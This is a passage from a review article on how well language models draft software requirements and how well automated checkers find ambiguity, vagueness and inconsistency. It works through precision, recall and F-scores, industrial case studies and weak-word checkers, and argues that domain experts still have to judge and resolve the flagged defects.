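# Human review of AI-generated software requirements: where ambiguity and inconsistency checkers still need expert judgement

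## Requirements, ambiguity and how checking errors are counted

A software requirement states what a system must do or what limits it must respect. Requirements are collected in a specification before programming starts, and programmers, testers and sometimes lawyers work from it. Most specifications are in ordinary language, which everyone on a project can read but people can easily interpret differently. Language models now draft many of them, and other automated tools check the drafts for vague, ambiguous or contradictory statements. These tools report defects in sound requirements and miss real ones. Someone who knows the field the system serves still has to decide which reports matter and which reading the author meant, and find the defects the tools missed.

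### Who writes requirements, and what a late defect costs

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) describes how software specifications are usually written. Software professionals write the specification for a client who does not work in software. They interview the client's representatives, watch them work and negotiate with them. A specialist in the client's field joins only occasionally. The representatives then have to confirm that the document captures what the client wanted. By the time a programmer has a question about the specification, its author has often moved to another project.

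On a large engineering project, many more people depend on the requirements than write them. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, by Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, analyses four and a half years of defect reports from a Bosch project to build a voltage converter for a mild hybrid car. Of about 50 team members, five were responsible for the system requirements and at least 30 built or tested from them. Engineers from the relevant domain reviewed the requirements with a system tester present. Reviews caught 509 of the 588 defects logged in the system requirements and missed the other 79.

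Those 79 took the most time to repair. Repairing a defect took between 3 and 5 working hours if the team found it early, and 23 hours on average if it surfaced in vehicle testing, because by then designs, code and tests were based on the faulty statement. The longest repair took 86 hours and resolved a contradiction in how 16 requirements, spread over several documents, described the interaction of error signals.

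Other estimates are steeper. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a NASA study of systems on the scale of a large spacecraft or military aircraft, sets the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit. Fixing the same error costs 3 to 8 units in design, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. That last range is too wide to justify quoting any single multiple. *Writing code during requirements determination* (Berry, 2022) tabulates estimates from many sources, which range from 6.7 to 1,000 times the early cost for an error found in testing.

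Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that delay did not consistently or substantially increase the effort to fix a defect. The median requirements defect took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest that modern languages and tools have made late changes much easier than they were in the 1970s, when people came to believe that delay makes defects harder to fix.

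The two accounts probably describe different kinds of project. The median project in the Menzies data lasted 61 days with a team of six, all the teams used the same closely logged development process, and the records stop at testing, before customers depend on the software. A converter for a car involves hardware, suppliers and a long chain of documents. It seems safe to say that late requirements defects are costly in long projects with many dependants, but not that they are costly in all software.

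### What can be wrong with a requirement

A statement is **ambiguous** if it has two or more distinct readings. For example, a requirement for a records system might read, "When an operator removes a record from a file, the system shall archive it promptly." The word "it" can mean the record or the file. If one programmer archives the removed record and another archives the file, both programs satisfy the requirement, but the second program loses the record because the file no longer contains it.

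Readers seldom notice that a requirement is ambiguous. Berry and his co-authors use the term "unconscious disambiguation" for taking the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) add that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it, so nobody asks for clarification.

"Promptly" has a different fault, **vagueness**. It has one meaning, but the boundary of that meaning is unclear. One second surely counts as prompt, a month surely does not, and an hour might. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which require the interpreter to choose among separate meanings, from vague ones, which require a decision about whether a particular case falls within a single meaning. The ambiguous "it" can therefore be fixed by substituting a noun, while "promptly" needs a number.

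Researchers do not all distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, which matters when comparing their figures. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) treats vagueness as related to ambiguity and notes a newer taxonomy that classifies it as a type of ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) applies the label "vagueness ambiguity" to missing detail. Its example is an instruction to return the product of a number's digits. Given 3526, a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180, and one that multiplies only the odd digits returns 15. However it is labelled, the instruction is ambiguous in the strict sense because it has two separate readings that produce different outputs.

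Now suppose the specification has two more rules, some pages apart. One requires the system to delete every archived record after 30 days, and the other requires it to keep every archived record for at least a year. Each is clear by itself, but no system can obey both once a record has been in the archive for a month. Two or more requirements are **inconsistent** when they cannot all be met in some situation that can occur. Different numbers alone do not make requirements inconsistent. A system that keeps everything for a year satisfies both "keep for at least 30 days" and "keep for at least a year". The situation must also be one that can occur. If the 30-day deletion rule covered only test records and the one-year rule only customer records, the rules would conflict only over a record that was both, and it takes someone who knows the business to tell whether such a record exists.

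A specification is **incomplete** when it leaves out something the builders need. The archiving rule covers removal by an operator, but no rule covers removal by an automatic clean-up job or the case where the archive is full. At Bosch, 154 of the 588 defects were omissions, 48 were ambiguities and 31 were inconsistencies. The largest class, with 205 defects, was incorrect requirements, such as those with a wrong parameter value or "less than" instead of "greater than". *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025) found similar problems in informal requirements, where 34 of 50 feature requests to open-source projects were ambiguous, incomplete or both.

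An ambiguity is **harmful** if people on the project would read the sentence in different ways, and **harmless** if they would not. For example, "it" misleads nobody if everyone knows that the archive holds single records and never whole files. The literature calls these nocuous and innocuous ambiguities, a distinction that *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) traces to work in the early 2000s. The paper also explains the related idea of a **requirement smell**, a surface sign, such as a weak verb or an unclear pronoun, that a requirement may be defective. One published catalogue lists 206 of them. A smell is only a reason to look again. At Bosch, 85 defects lay in the wording, and 73 of these were mostly cosmetic because readers gave the sentence its intended meaning anyway. The other 12 were ambiguities, which were treacherous because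 a wrong result from such a requirement can look plausible. One of these requirements called for an "average" without specifying which samples to average.

### Detecting, judging and resolving

Reviewing a requirement involves noticing a possible defect, judging whether it matters, and resolving it. Discussions of automated checking often treat these three jobs as one, although they require different knowledge.

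Detecting problems mostly takes a command of language and a good memory for the document. A careful reader with no experience of archives can spot the problems with "it" and "promptly". The conflict between the retention rules is harder to spot only because the rules are pages apart. Kamsties and colleagues note that programs can find inconsistencies and some kinds of incompleteness mechanically. Noticing other omissions takes experience, such as having run an archive and knowing to ask what happens when it fills up.

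Judging a requirement depends on how the people on the project will read it, and on what follows if they read it differently. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework* lists the context that a reader draws on: the neighbouring requirements, the rest of the document, knowledge of the domain, and common sense. A tool can have the whole document and still lack knowledge that the project's engineers take for granted. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) scored ten language models against experts on the criteria of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). They likewise hold that assessing a requirement takes contextual understanding and engineering knowledge as well as language processing.

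Resolving an ambiguity or inconsistency requires knowing what the client wants and having the authority to decide. Whether "promptly" becomes five seconds or the end of the working day depends on the users' needs and the budget. The retention clash may depend on a law that appears nowhere in the specification. A tool can offer candidate rewrites, but if it replaces "it" with one reading without flagging the change, the client doesn't get to decide and the text no longer shows that a decision was needed. According to *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*, a tool can at best show potential ambiguities, and the user determines whether each is real and rewrites the text.

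Checkers fall into three families. Rule-based checkers search for listed words and sentence patterns, and would flag "promptly" wherever it appeared. Language models read the text and describe in prose what seems wrong, without relying on a fixed list. Logic solvers need each requirement translated from ordinary language into logic, a step called formalization. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, can then prove that the two retention rules conflict. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this method to a dialysis machine.

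### Counting a checker's errors

A **flag** is a tool's report that a requirement may have a defect. To count how often flags are right, researchers compare them with a **reference judgement**. *Empirical Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering Tasks* (Berry, 2022) describes the usual way to get one, in which several domain experts mark the defects separately and then agree on a common list. Such lists can be disputed. In a check on 16 of the Bosch defect reports, raters agreed on the type of defect in 75% of cases, which counts as moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

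Suppose a specification has 200 requirements and the experts agree that 20 are defective. A tool flags 40, of which 15 are real defects.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 155 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

**Recall** is the share of real defects that the tool finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. **Precision** is the share of flags that point to real defects, here 15 of 40, or 37.5%. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound requirements that the tool wrongly flags, here 25 of 180, or about 14%. Even at a 14% false-alarm rate, well over half of the flags are wrong, because sound requirements outnumber defective ones nine to one. Accuracy is more misleading still, because this tool classifies 170 of the 200 requirements correctly, or 85%, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%.

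Researchers often want one number, and the common choice is the F-score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the example gives F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 0.75 / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.50. With β = 2, recall counts for more, and F2 = 5 × 0.375 × 0.75 / (4 × 0.375 + 0.75) = 0.625, or 0.63 after rounding. *ReqSeek* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of counts. The denominator includes false alarms once and missed defects β² times, so F2 gives one missed defect the same weight as four false alarms.

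The choice of β can reverse a ranking. A more cautious second tool might flag only 10 requirements, 8 of them correctly, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. It would score higher than the original tool on F1 (0.53 to 0.50) but lower on F2 (0.44 to 0.63).

The right score depends on how much harm a miss does. Berry argues for recall because people build these tools to find defects that are hard to spot in a long document, whereas a false alarm is easy to dismiss once somebody looks at it. A tool with 98% precision and 50% recall still leaves the reviewer to read the whole document. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) reports F2 for similar reasons in the related task of finding which code implements which requirement. *ReqSeek*, by contrast, uses a score that favours precision because it collects requirements to build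 a data set, where a miss only makes the collection smaller but a false hit contaminates it. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016), whose rule-based checker averaged 59% precision and 82% recall, acknowledges that one could argue for precision in smell checking as well. Berry's own method includes an estimate of how much of a nuisance another false alarm is.

He also objects to judging a score by itself. A recall of 75% is good if experts working by hand find 60% of the defects and poor if they find 90%. A tool passes his test if recall after a person has vetted its flags is higher than people achieve unaided, and if the vetting takes less time than a manual search.

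### The defects that nobody flagged

In the worked example, a reviewer who reads only the 40 flagged requirements reads a fifth of the document and can find at most 15 of the 20 defects. If the reviewer also dismisses two real defects by mistake, recall after review falls to 13 of 20, or 65%. The five defects the checker missed are among the 160 requirements that nobody reads, so they go to the programmers as approved text and do not appear in the review record.

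Reading those 160 requirements is dull work, since only about one in 32 is defective, compared with one in ten in the whole document. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long late fixes take. Suppose a careful reading takes five minutes per requirement, just over 13 hours in all, and catches all five defective ones. At Bosch, ambiguities that escaped review took an average of 11 hours each to repair, though that figure comes from only seven ambiguities. At that rate, five repairs would take about 55 hours, roughly four times as long as the reading. At the 24-minute median that Menzies and colleagues recorded for system testing, five repairs would take two hours, and the reading would be hard to justify unless a failure in use could hurt someone.

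Reviewers may be tempted to rely on the tool's flags instead of doing their own checking. This is **automation bias**, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as over-reliance on automated outputs that discounts contradictory information. It leads to two kinds of error, which a definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, calls omission and commission. A reviewer commits an omission error by overlooking a problem because the tool did not flag it, as with the five defects above. A reviewer commits a commission error by following wrong advice, for instance by rewriting one of the 25 sound requirements because the tool flagged it.

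## Requirements drafted by a language model at an IT consulting company

*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, by Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues, describes a trial at Fincons Group, an IT consultancy with about 2,000 staff. In the summer of 2024, Fincons tried using language models to write up requirements, which its analysts normally do by hand. The test case was Availability, a feature of AllRights, a system that media companies use to manage digital rights. Availability tells users when and where they may distribute a film or programme under its licences. Fincons analysts had already specified the feature, so the researchers could compare the models' work with theirs.

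### What the models received and produced

The models and the analysts started from the same two slide decks and collection of meeting minutes. One deck set out the strategy for managing availability, and the other covered search filters and screen layouts. The minutes recorded intensive sessions in which international teams tried to align their requirements.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each model summarised the documents, wrote user stories from the summary, wrote an overview of the feature, and expanded every story into a functional design specification, the document Fincons gives its programmers. A user story is a one-sentence requirement of the form "As a [role], I want [goal], so that [benefit]". The researchers had each model write the stories 30 times and kept the ones that recurred most often.

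The summary was necessary because two of the three models could process only a few pages of text at a time. Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lost important information. They also instructed the models to leave out dates, locations and countries, which seems risky for a feature that tracks licences by date and territory. They did not test whether this caused any requirements to be missed. Newer models can read documents of this length whole, so a summary is probably no longer necessary.

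The analysts had written 19 stories. GPT-4o wrote 20, which together matched 12 of the analysts' stories. At least three of the 19 had no counterpart from any model, because they covered needs that the analysts knew about but the documents contained too little about.

A generated story could also be counted as a match while missing a requirement. One analyst story asks for a basic search and requires the system to decide, from the search parameters, whether to run it synchronously (the user waits for the result) or asynchronously (it runs in the background). GPT-3.5's counterpart lists things to search for but omits that decision. The researchers were checking whether the stories covered the same content, and they counted this one as covered. A programmer working from GPT-3.5's version would not know that the system has to make the decision.

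### How the stories scored

The Quality User Stories framework lists 13 criteria for a good user story. The researchers checked some of these with AQUSA, a program that examines a story's form. Among other things, it looks for stories that join two features with "and" or depart from the common format. Two of the researchers scored every story from 1 (not acceptable) to 3 (good) on five criteria that depend on meaning, then settled their differences. The criteria were whether the story names a specific feature, gives a clear reason, describes a problem instead of a solution, uses clear language and avoids contradicting itself. A story that scored 1 on any of them was rejected.

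| | Analysts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 19 | 13 | 20 | 14 |
| Stories with a defect of form | 7 (37%) | 7 (54%) | 2 (10%) | 1 (7%) |
| Stories the researchers rejected | 3 (16%) | 3 (23%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (29%) |
| Specific feature | 2.38 | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.21 |
| Clear reason | 2.92 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.71 |
| Clear language | 2.62 | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| No self-contradiction | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.86 |
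| Mean of the five criteria | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.60 |

The means in the last row are recalculated from the five scores. The published averages for the models repeat their scores for self-contradiction, which makes all three look better than the analysts. GPT-4o and the analysts are level on the recalculated means. The rejection rates don't support a ranking either, since each is based on three or four stories.

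Llama's stories had the fewest defects of form, but the researchers rejected them at the highest rate, so a team that chose a model using AQUSA alone would have picked Llama. A larger gap in the scoring is that none of the five criteria covers whether the client wants the feature, so a story could score 3 on all of them and still be wrong.

### What the analyst said

According to Pasquale and colleagues, the analyst who had written the original documents was the only person in the company who knew enough to assess the drafts. She had little time, so she reviewed one representative document of each type.

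She found the drafts coherent and well structured but short on detail. She said the user stories gave "a list of feature without giving specificity on the concrete functionality" to build. The overview read like a high-level checklist and needed a lot of work from an analyst. The design specifications lacked the technical depth and precision that programmers need, and GPT-3.5's documents contained repetition that needed cutting. On a five-point scale, she gave the models 4 for raising productivity and for usefulness in daily work, and 3 for speed and for document quality.

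She estimated that drafting with a model could save 10% to 15% of the time, mostly because an analyst no longer starts from a blank page. Nobody timed the work or counted the corrections. Her estimate may be too low, since Pasquale and colleagues warn that an analyst may play down a tool that threatens her role, or too high if she underestimated how long it takes to find what a draft leaves out. The fees for running the models were between €3.60 and €24.80 per model, so almost all the cost is the analyst's time.

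### Ten models compared with experts and students

The Fincons models could not use what the analysts knew but had not written down. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, tested ten models in a setting where everything the customer knew was in writing. The software was for running a summer camp, and experts had written 53 user stories for it. In an earlier experiment, 30 students had each interviewed a person playing the customer and then written at least 50 stories, 1,530 in all. The researchers replaced the students with 30 copies of each model. Another copy played the customer and answered from the 53 expert stories. The models wrote 14,540 stories.

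The two best models matched 96% of the expert stories, against 53% for the students. A match means that an automatic measure found two stories similar enough. When people checked 40 matched pairs, they agreed that 29 had the same meaning. Even allowing for doubtful matches, the models were good at writing down what a customer told them. That fits the Fincons result, where the stories that every model missed were ones the documents barely covered.

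There were too many stories for people to score, so Claude 3 Opus judged their quality on the same five criteria. In an earlier test on 153 stories, it had agreed closely with people about which were acceptable. It rejected 9% of the expert stories and 15% of the students'. The rate for the ten models ranged from 17% to 77%, and was about 25% for models in the middle. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest rate, but it was scoring its own stories. Models used as judges also miss defects on individual quality criteria, and Shefa and colleagues report how often.

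The models lost most points for not explaining why a user would want a feature. GPT-4 averaged 1.54 out of 3 for clear reasons, while the experts averaged 2.66. Nine of the ten models beat the experts on clear language. In *From Reviews to Requirements*, Sakib, Akhand and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in form when three models turned 1,000 health app reviews into user stories. A trained classifier scored the models above two human experts on seven of nine criteria, including lack of ambiguity. The models did slightly worse at keeping stories independent of each other and avoiding duplication.

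All of these models are at least a generation old, so their rejection rates are probably higher than a current model's would be. The scoring also doesn't measure whether a story is accurate, so a story with no stated reason may still describe exactly what the camp needs.

### Requirements generated from source code

Reviewers can more easily check whether a requirement is true when its source is a working program. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements for two programs of 24,000 to 28,000 lines each, a ride-hailing application built by students and the desktop version of the messaging application Mattermost. In six one-hour sessions, doctoral students with experience in requirements work labelled 188 requirements. They recorded whether the code implemented each one and marked any smells from a list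 of 14.

The model presented 114 of the 188 requirements as accurate descriptions of the code. The reviewers confirmed 107 of these, or 94%, and found no implementation for the other seven. Six of the seven came from the student project, perhaps because its code was less orderly.

The researchers also told the model to write some requirements that the code did not meet, as a control group. It wrote 41, but the published scores imply that the reviewers judged the code to meet 38 of them. Some of those judgements may be wrong, because the reviewers worked from excerpts that another automated step had selected. Still, the model often seems to have described existing features when asked for absent ones, so its own label is weak evidence of whether the code meets a requirement.

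The 94% acceptance rate is the highest in any of these studies, but it measures how well the requirements match the program. If the program has a bug, an accurate description turns the bug into a requirement. The reviewers could not have noticed this because they had access only to the code, not to the client.

### Four kinds of defect

Finding **missing requirements** mostly takes a reader who knows the field, as with the full archive. A wording checker can detect an empty slot in a template, as when AQUSA flagged 10% of the stories from one model, Grok Beta, because they named no user. At Fincons, the three missing needs were found only because the analysts had already written their own stories.

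**Invented requirements** are requirements that nobody requested. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, studied them at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read twelve hour-long interviews with staff and extracted the requirements they had stated. At the best setting it found all of them, but only 73% of its 22 stories were right. In most of the false ones, the model had turned a remark that a task was manual into a request to automate it. In one case an interviewee said that a process was now automated and added "right?" to confirm it, and the model wrote a story requesting that the process be automated.

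A wording check cannot detect this, but a reviewer does not always need to know the client to notice it. Anyone who reads the interview can see that the speaker was describing something that exists, and the eSentire tool links every story to the passage it came from. Expertise matters more when the model goes beyond what people said. Amazon's programming tool Kiro, for example, adds requirements by itself, and the eSentire tool inferred 104 that no interviewee had stated. Two company experts judged on average that 75% of those 104 would save time, though they agreed only moderately with each other. In about a sixth of their comments, they pointed out that the software named in the proposal could not do what the model suggested.

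**Imprecise requirements** are the target of wording checkers, which find some of them. Korn and colleagues found at least one smell in 38 (25%) of the 155 requirements that the model was supposed to have written cleanly. The most common smells were several behaviours combined in one statement and passive verbs that hid who does what. One requirement covered a notification that appears silently when a notification sound is configured. Readers could not tell whether this happened only once right after the setting changed or every time.

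The Fincons analyst complained of a different kind of imprecision, in which the stories named features without the detail needed to build them. A sentence can do that without any weak words. People also disagree about smells. When a second reviewer labelled the same requirements from code, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement), and two of the researchers had to write common rules and settle the differences.

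**Contradictory requirements** seem to be rare within a generated set. Quattrocchi and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek, compare stories from the camp experiment two at a time, and it reported only about four contradictions in some 35,000 pairs. At Fincons, the analysts' stories scored lower on self-contradiction than those of any model. But pairwise comparison misses conflicts that appear only when three requirements are combined, and nobody measured how many contradictions DeepSeek overlooked. It also misses conflicts with anything outside the generated set. The eSentire story about automation is consistent with every other story in its set but conflicts with the company's existing system, which a checker can't detect from the specification alone.

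### Does clean wording hide wrong requirements?

Generated requirements arguably deserve special suspicion because they are often fluent and free of surface ambiguity, so they pass a wording check even when they state the wrong thing.

The claim about surface ambiguity is only partly right. Nine of the ten models in the camp experiment beat the experts on clear language. But the two researchers who scored the Fincons stories found the analysts' language clearer than that of all three models, and a quarter of the supposedly clean requirements generated from code had wording defects. The model that generated those requirements was the newest in any of these comparisons and had been told to write well-formed requirements. A wording check on generated drafts would therefore still find many defects.

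The claim that a wrong requirement can pass such a check has better support. AQUSA flagged 2% of the camp stories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the scoring by meaning rejected 33%. Most of those rejections were probably for missing reasons, which are a fault but don't make a story false, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Five small open models wrote specifications from 90 app reviews. Although the models are old and weak and a single evaluator gave the scores, the specifications were clearer than they were faithful to the reviews, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for clarity and 3.0 for fidelity. Some contained fabricated requirements.

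The eSentire story shows how a wording check might even make things worse. It was a request to automate the process so that handling it would be "more efficient and consistent". Many checkers flag comparatives such as "more", and an editor might respond by replacing the phrase with a target, such as 20% less handling time. The requirement would then be precise and testable, but it would still describe something the company already had.

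Having people check rewordings of their own requirements helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 people each wrote five requirements for a programming environment, and GPT-4o reworded them. The participants generally preferred the new versions, including on how well they matched the original intent, but reported factual or logical errors in 7 of the 130. The ten most experienced participants reported six of these among the 50 rewordings they judged, and the other sixteen reported one among 80. It seems at least as likely that the less experienced participants overlooked some errors as that they received fewer. If they did overlook some, the true rate is nearer to the experienced group's 12% than to the overall 5%.

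A reviewer's sense that a requirement looks right gives little protection against errors. In *Adapt the Object to the Subject*, Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) showed 31 practitioners a mix of requirements from public data sets and requirements that GPT-5.5 had just generated from a one- or two-sentence description of each person's own system. The practitioners found the generated requirements more like those they see at work and felt more confident about acting on them. Deliberate wording defects did not change the ratings. Beyond the short description, the model had no information about what those clients wanted.

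None of these studies ran an automatic wording checker over a set of requirements known to be false, so there is no good estimate of how many would pass. The false stories from eSentire suggest that most would, and that any flags would point to the wrong problem.

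## Weak words in industrial requirements and checkers that learn from engineers

Automatic checks on the wording of requirements are much older than language models. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* reviews several, including ARM, which counted how often certain phrases occurred in a document. Its developers tried it on 46 NASA specifications. Later tools flag individual words and sentences. When engineers in the car industry tried such tools on their own documents, most of the flagged wording turned out to be harmless.

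### How word lists and grammar patterns produce flags

The checker in *Rapid quality assurance* first splits a document into items, such as the rows of a table. It then labels every word with its grammatical role and dictionary form, so that "was" and "were" both count as "be". Finally, it applies its rules and marks each hit in the text, much as a spell checker does.

Most of the rules are lists of words and phrases, such as "user friendly", "sufficient" and "as far as possible". Others use the grammatical labels. One flags every superlative adjective, and another flags pronouns that stand in for a noun. The pronoun rule would flag the "it" in the earlier archiving example, even if the context made its meaning clear.

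When a user rejects a flag, the checker hides it but does not change the rule, so it flags the same word again in the next requirement.

SREE, a checker that Berry developed with Tjong, relies on very large word lists to try to find every ambiguity. It leaves out grammatical analysis, which makes mistakes that can hide defects. In two case studies, 66% to 68% of its flags were correct.

Precision figures like that depend heavily on who decides what is correct. *Rapid quality assurance* also reviews work by Gleich and colleagues, who tested a checker against passages that readers had marked as ambiguous and found a precision of 34%. When they used a second reference, based mostly on written guidelines, precision rose to as much as 97%. Nearly every flag marked a breach of the guidelines, but about two thirds marked wording that the readers had not found ambiguous.

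### Why most flags in car requirements were harmless

*Description and Comparative Analysis of QuRE* (Femmer, Houdek and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Mercedes-Benz, the specification for a single electronic device has between 100 and 2,000 pages and refers to 30 to 300 other documents. The company keeps a catalogue of 103 **weak words**, terms such as "long" or "adequate" that can leave a requirement vague. A search of more than 100 specifications found over 100,000 requirements that contained one.

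In 2015 Jennifer Krisch and Frank Houdek presented the results of a weak-word checker to practitioners in the car industry. *Rapid quality assurance* reports that only 12% of the checker's flags were right. If the same rate held for 100,000 requirements with one flag each, about 88,000 of the flags would be false.

The rate varies a great deal with the pattern. Krisch (2017), in *Sprachliche Kontrolle von Anforderungsdokumenten*, a doctoral thesis on the language of Daimler's specifications, went through the hits for several patterns by hand:

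| Pattern | Language | Hits examined | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "should" | English | 556 | 541 | 97% |
| "large" | English | 124 | 70 | 56% |
| "sollte" or "sollten" ("should") | German | 328 | 156 | 48% |
| Pronoun that could grammatically refer to two or more nouns | German | 19,598 | 258 | 1.3% |
| Passive that does not name who acts | English | 711 | 2 | 0.3% |

Textbooks on requirements advise against the passive because it can hide who does what. One of Krisch's German examples gives conditions under which the activation of a system "can be started", without naming who or what starts it. When she judged the 711 English passives in isolation, 236 (a third) left the actor unclear. When she also read the neighbouring requirements and tables, only two did. She warns that this may not hold for other documents. Each of her specifications describes a single component, so the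 actor is usually that component or the supplier. A missing actor could matter more in a system spread over many components.

An experiment with 15 participants, nearly all students, seemed to support the textbooks. Each participant read seven one-sentence requirements and diagrammed the people and things in them and the connections between them. Those who read passive versions missed 7.9 connections on average, compared with 4.1 for those who read active versions. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci et al., 2024) reanalysed the data, allowing for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between requirements, and found a much weaker effect. The participants also saw each sentence alone, and Krisch too found many passives unclear when they were read that way.

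Pronouns follow the same pattern. German pronouns must agree with their noun in gender and number, so a program can work out which nouns are grammatically possible, but not which of them makes sense. In one requirement, "sie" could refer to a test, the safeguarding of a design or the design itself, but the sentence goes on to say that "sie" simulates long periods of standing under load, which only a test does. Krisch concluded that the rule was not worth using in practice. A reviewer using it would have to check 76 pronouns for every harmful one, compared with 116 of the same types without any tool, so the rule removes only about a third of the work.

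The 97% for "should" is not directly comparable with the figures for pronouns and passives because it comes from a stricter test. In these specifications, "must" marks an obligation and "should" an option. Krisch counted a "should" as harmful whenever the sentence alone left open which was meant, and as harmless mainly where it meant "if", as in "Should the supply voltage fall". Some requirements writers apparently use "should" because it sounds more polite than "must". Under one requirement, retaining straps should not be located near the face. This is an obligation because a strap there could hurt someone, but a reader has to understand the hazard to know that.

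Companies outside the car industry have tried similar patterns. At a railway signalling manufacturer, one of the company's engineers wrote patterns for each typical class of defect, and the team ran them on 1,866 requirements already annotated by hand for defects. Two domain experts then reviewed the flags that disagreed with the annotations. This review is worthwhile in any such test, because a flag with no matching annotation may be a false alarm or a defect the annotators missed.

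### The case for tolerating false flags

Berry would accept many of these flags, since he favours recall over precision. In *Empirical Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering Tasks*, he turns that preference into a number by setting β, the weight on recall in the F-score, to the ratio of two times:

β = time to find one real defect by hand ÷ time to reject one false flag

In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 requirements, or one in ten, are defective. If a careful reading takes five minutes per requirement, finding one defect by hand takes about 50 minutes. If rejecting a false flag also takes five minutes, β is 10. With that β, the tool in the example scores 0.74, and the more cautious tool, which was slightly ahead with β = 1, scores 0.40. In practice a flag points to a particular word, so rejecting it is probably quicker and β higher.

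Because the formula squares β, a value of 10 gives one miss the weight of 100 false flags. For a miss to count as exactly ten false flags, β must be the square root of 10, about 3.2. The scores are then 0.69 and 0.42, and the ranking stays the same.

Berry's ratio treats every rejection as equally quick and careful, but reviewers can tire of false flags, and someone who has just dismissed 20 may dismiss the next one without reading it. A plain word list would have been wrong on 65% of the uses of "sollte" in the documents that Krisch used to develop her rules, and she thought that users would not accept such a tool. If a tool finds every defect but raises so many false flags that the reviewer wrongly rejects a third of the real ones, recall after review is 67%. If a more selective tool finds 90% of the defects and its reviewer wrongly rejects only a tenth of them, recall is 81%.

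This means a tool's recall alone isn't enough to judge it. That doesn't refute Berry, who measures recall after a person has vetted the flags. A rule that is right once in 76 flags would strain any reviewer's patience, however heavily β weights recall.

### Rules that read the context

Writing rules for harmless uses of weak words can reduce false flags. Krisch, Dick and colleagues did this for German car specifications in *A Lexical Resource for the Identification of "Weak Words"*. Their rules would flag "a long cycle" but not "a long cycle of 3 seconds", since the number gives its length. They also kept lists of technical terms, because a "light utility vehicle" is a class of vehicle and nobody needs to specify how light it is.

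The rules found 93% of the problematic uses in 2,394 sentences that the researchers had not used to write them, and 86% of the flags were correct. The specifications repeat many phrases with small changes, which probably helped. About 15 of the roughly 45 words the researchers analysed never caused a problem, so the simplest improvement was to drop those from the list.

But each rule covers only the wording that its author foresaw. Krisch's English rules for "large" found 67 of the 70 harmful uses in unseen documents, with seven false flags. One rule treats a number shortly after the word as a sign that the size is specified, so it cleared a requirement about large reflectors "having 60 m distance difference", although the 60 metres is a distance and the size of the reflectors is not specified. Another rule clears "large enough" but did not recognise the misspelling "large enougth".

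The rules also took a lot of work to write. The German set needed about 400 rules for 30 words, and the English set had to be written separately. For passives and pronouns, Krisch did not manage to write any rules that separated harmful from harmless uses, because the difference depended on what readers knew about the system.

### A checker that learns from verdicts and reasons

Unterbusch and Vogelsang (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration*, propose that engineers teach a checker by judging its output instead of writing rules. The system first uses a word list to find every requirement with a weak word. A language model then writes a sentence of reasoning about whether the word makes the requirement ambiguous, and labels the requirement "defect" or "not defect". The engineer accepts or corrects the reasoning, the label or both, and the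 system stores the result.

When a new requirement arrives, the system finds the stored cases with the most similar text. It puts six defective and six harmless ones into the model's prompt, each with its reason, and places the most similar case last because models tend to give more weight to text at the end of a prompt. The examples change with each requirement and improve as more cases are stored, without retraining the model.

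#### The Mercedes-Benz data

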